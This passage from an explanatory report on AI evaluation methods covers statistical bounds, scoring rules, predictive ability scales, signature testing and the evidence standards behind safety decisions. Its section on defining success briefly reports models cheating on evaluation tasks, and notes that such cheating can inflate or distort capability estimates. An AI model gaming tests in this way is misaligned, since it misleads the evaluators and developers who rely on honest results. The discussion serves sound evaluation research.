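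Testers can calculate how much a run of successes establishes. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
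| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a company using the model for 10,000 similar tasks a day could face 300 failures. A single failure in the 100 questions would raise the upper limit to 4.7%.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testers drew them at random from the tasks they care about. Benchmarks often break the first assumption. If the 100 questions are 10 templates with 10 sets of numbers each, and a model that can solve one version of a template can solve them all, the test amounts to only 10 trials. The failure rate on new templates could then be as high as 26%.

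### Deciding beforehand what counts as success

Testers also have to define success before they see the results. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The scoring rule therefore changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, although METR did not consider these figures robust and its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

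How testers should count attempts in which a model cheats depends on the claim they are testing. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but a security team that wants to know whether the model can get past a check by any means should count some of the same attempts as successes. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, testers would discard attempts in which the model was trying to get a high score rather than do the task. But if a model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do honestly, discarding those attempts makes it look more able than it is. Testers who choose among these rules after seeing the results could pick whichever one best supports the conclusion they prefer.

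### Predicting success on new tasks

If testers know what a model can do, they should be able to predict which new questions it will get right. An average score is little help, because it implies the same chance of a correct answer on easy and hard questions.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other minds, and mostly run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. The story about Sally and Anne might score 4 for modelling minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those that five people had settled on for a sample of the questions.

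The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. For each scale, they plotted how a model's success fell as the demand rose, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They fitted a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the demand of the question, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the model's ability, the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science knowledge was 4.3. If k were 1, it would correctly answer about 79% of questions at demand level 3 and 33% at level 5. Adding many hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but barely change its estimated ability.

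Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would get each question right. They scored its predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
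| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well as the program that used ratings on familiar tasks, but slightly worse on new ones (0.79). Training it took 300 hours for each model under test, compared with 4 seconds for the program.

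This is good evidence for claims of reliable success, because it covers tasks that the program had not seen and predicts failures as well as successes. But the predictions got worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. The strongest model in the study was o1, which newer models have far surpassed. The ratings are weaker evidence that a model has a capacity. A high rating for modelling minds means that a question seems to require modelling minds, but a model may answer it some other way. Only about 300 questions were rated as requiring much of it.

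### Errors that reveal a process

Testers can learn more about a model's underlying process from its errors than from its average score. In signature testing, which Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2022 for animals and machines, researchers work out what errors and limits a particular mechanism would produce and then look for them.

Suppose a subject has to say which of two numbers is larger. It might have a rough sense of their sizes, like positions on a line, and find them harder to tell apart when their ratio is close to 1. Or it might compare the digits from left to right until it finds a difference, with a small chance of error at each step.

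| Pair | Ratio of smaller to larger | Digits to compare | Rough sense of size | Digit by digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 and 301 | 0.993 | 1 | Harder | Easier |
| 510 and 519 | 0.983 | 3 | Easier | Harder |

Both methods could produce the same average score, but each would produce more errors on a different kind of pair. A tester can therefore find evidence for one method over the other by giving the subject many pairs of each kind.

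People show signs of a "mental number line", such as taking longer to compare numbers that are close together. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, cite earlier work that found the same patterns in language models. That work measured how similar a model's internal representations of two numbers were and assumed that greater similarity would make a comparison slower. It did not measure the models' response times or error rates. Numbers of similar size often appear in similar sentences, so a model could learn similar representations for them without using those representations to compare sizes. Shah and Varma warn that such indirect links make results hard to interpret.

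A signature also has to be one that few rival explanations predict. In the tests of transitive inference, people did better on items that were further apart, but so did a learner that only kept scores. An unfamiliar signature can be more informative. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes networks that recognise objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, but fail on images with alterations that people cannot see. If people recognised objects by the same process, they would make the same errors, so the networks probably rely on something else, such as texture.

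### Combining several tests

Several tests of one capacity can provide strong evidence even if each is fairly weak. If the results are independent once we know whether the subject has the capacity, we can multiply their likelihood ratios:

odds after = odds before × R₁ × R₂ × R₃

Suppose a subject with the capacity independently passes each of three tests with probability 90%, and one without it independently passes them with probabilities of 30%, 22.5% and 18%. A subject with the capacity is then 3, 4 and 5 times as likely to pass the respective tests, so passing all three multiplies the odds that a subject has the capacity by 60. Someone who began at even odds should be 98% confident that it does.

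The calculation fails if the tests share a weakness. Suppose 10% of subjects without the capacity know a shortcut, perhaps from reading about this type of test, and pass as often as subjects that have the capacity. The table keeps the overall pass rates, and therefore the three ratios, the same as before.

| Test | With the capacity | Without it, knows the shortcut (10%) | Without it, no shortcut (90%) | Without it, overall |
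|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 23.3% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| All three | 72.9% | 72.9% | 0.35% | 7.6% |

Passing all three tests now multiplies the odds by only 9.6 (72.9/7.6), which would raise a probability of 50% to 91%. More tests of the same kind would barely help, because one in ten subjects without the capacity does as well on every test as those with it, so the ratio can never exceed 10.

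A control condition that blocks the shortcut avoids this limit. If subjects with the capacity pass it 90% of the time and those without it pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a subject has the capacity by another 9, for a total factor of about 86. Adding one good control therefore adds more evidence than adding any number of tests that share the weakness. In practice nobody knows exactly how many subjects have a shortcut, so testers should choose tests that differ in format, setting and type of response.

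### Published principles for testing models

Several researchers have drawn on studies of children and animals to propose principles for testing models. Mitchell lists six principles and cites similar guides by Michael Frank (2023), Anna Ivanova (2025), Voudouris and colleagues (2025), and Rane and colleagues. *Position*, by Rane and colleagues, sets out five principles. The table compares Mitchell's list with related advice.

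| Mitchell's principle | Example of what can go wrong | Related advice |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for your own human-centred biases | A monkey that seems to smile is terrified | Frank: study models as psychologists study infants, as if they were alien intelligences |
| Doubt every hypothesis and test the alternatives | People believed that Clever Hans could add | Rane and colleagues: prefer a simpler process if it explains the result |
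| Vary the test items | GPT models did worse with a reordered alphabet | Rane and colleagues: also test orders that contradict general knowledge |
| Be curious about mechanisms | A model found the middle colour by sorting numbers | Rane and colleagues: say "functional" when the mechanism is unknown |
| Separate competence from performance | Piaget's infants may have forgotten to search | Voudouris and colleagues: check that the test suits the subject |
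| Analyse failures and publish negative results | An average score hides why a model fails | Rane and colleagues: compare accuracy on near and distant items |

The guides share most of this advice but differ in emphasis. Rane and colleagues recommend Morgan's Canon, which mainly guards against overestimating a subject's capacities, while Voudouris and colleagues worry as much about underestimating them as overestimating them.

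Mitchell thinks AI researchers neglect these principles partly because their conferences reward novelty. Reviewers often dismiss replications as "incremental", so few researchers do the kind of repeated checking that settled the dispute about infants and helpers.

### A dispute over human-level intelligence

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in a Nature essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), that behaviour already provides enough evidence to say it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent, once we make fair comparisons and avoid human-centred bias. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, a sympathetic response, they define general intelligence as breadth and depth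 of ability, without requiring perfection.

This standard has much in its favour. We judge one another by it, and since no person is competent at everything, it would be unfair to deny that a model is intelligent just because it fails at some tasks.

The critics object to different steps in the argument. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro reply that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. This objection challenges the evidence for reliable success, and better tests could answer it. It would be much weaker if models did as well on unfamiliar practical work as their scores suggest.

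Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to functionalism, the theory of mind behind the essay, which holds that a state is a belief or a thought because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. Better scores would not answer this objection, because it concerns the step from behaving intelligently to being intelligent. But functionalism does not strictly imply that matching behaviour is enough. As Da Pelo and colleagues explain, Hilary Putnam's original version also required a mental state to have the right relations to other mental states, and a functionalist could deny that Block's lookup table has these.

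Whether Chen and colleagues are right depends on what they mean by general intelligence. If they mean broad and deep competence, behaviour is the right kind of evidence, and the remaining question is whether the tests were good enough. If they also mean having the capacities that produce such competence in people, they need evidence about how the model produces its behaviour too. "Human-level intelligence" can be read in either sense, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

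### How much evidence a decision needs

How much evidence is needed also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Philosophers call the danger of acting on a false conclusion inductive risk. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that scientists who use opaque models to explain phenomena should check them more strictly when this risk is greater.

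A simple calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Suppose that acting as though a model has an ability costs C if it does not, and failing to act costs H if it does. If p is the probability that it has the ability, acting is better on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C/(C + H)

The costs in the table are invented.

| Decision | Cost of acting if the ability is absent | Cost of not acting if it is present | Act if p is above |
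|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards against a dangerous skill | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Publish the claim that a model has a capacity | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Let a model diagnose patients without a doctor | 19 | 1 | 95% |

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and the model then passes the three tests with the shared weakness. The likelihood ratio of 9.6 raises the probability to about 16%. That is enough to justify safeguards but far too little to support a scientific claim that the model has the skill. The developer can consistently add safeguards while saying that the model probably lacks the skill.

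A safety decision may require only a weaker claim. If a model reliably gives correct instructions for making a poison, it is dangerous whether it worked them out or memorised them. Scientists who want to attribute knowledge of chemistry to the model have to rule out memorisation, but a developer deciding whether to block the answers does not. Whether the model memorised the instructions matters for safety only when the developer wants to know if it could also help with poisons that nobody has described.

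A developer needs strong evidence before concluding that a dangerous ability is absent. If a model fails in all of 100 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, someone making another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Harding and Sharadin point out that for some harmful abilities, even a single success may be a concern. The 3% limit applies only to the prompts and tools the testers used, so they need to have tried hard to elicit the ability.
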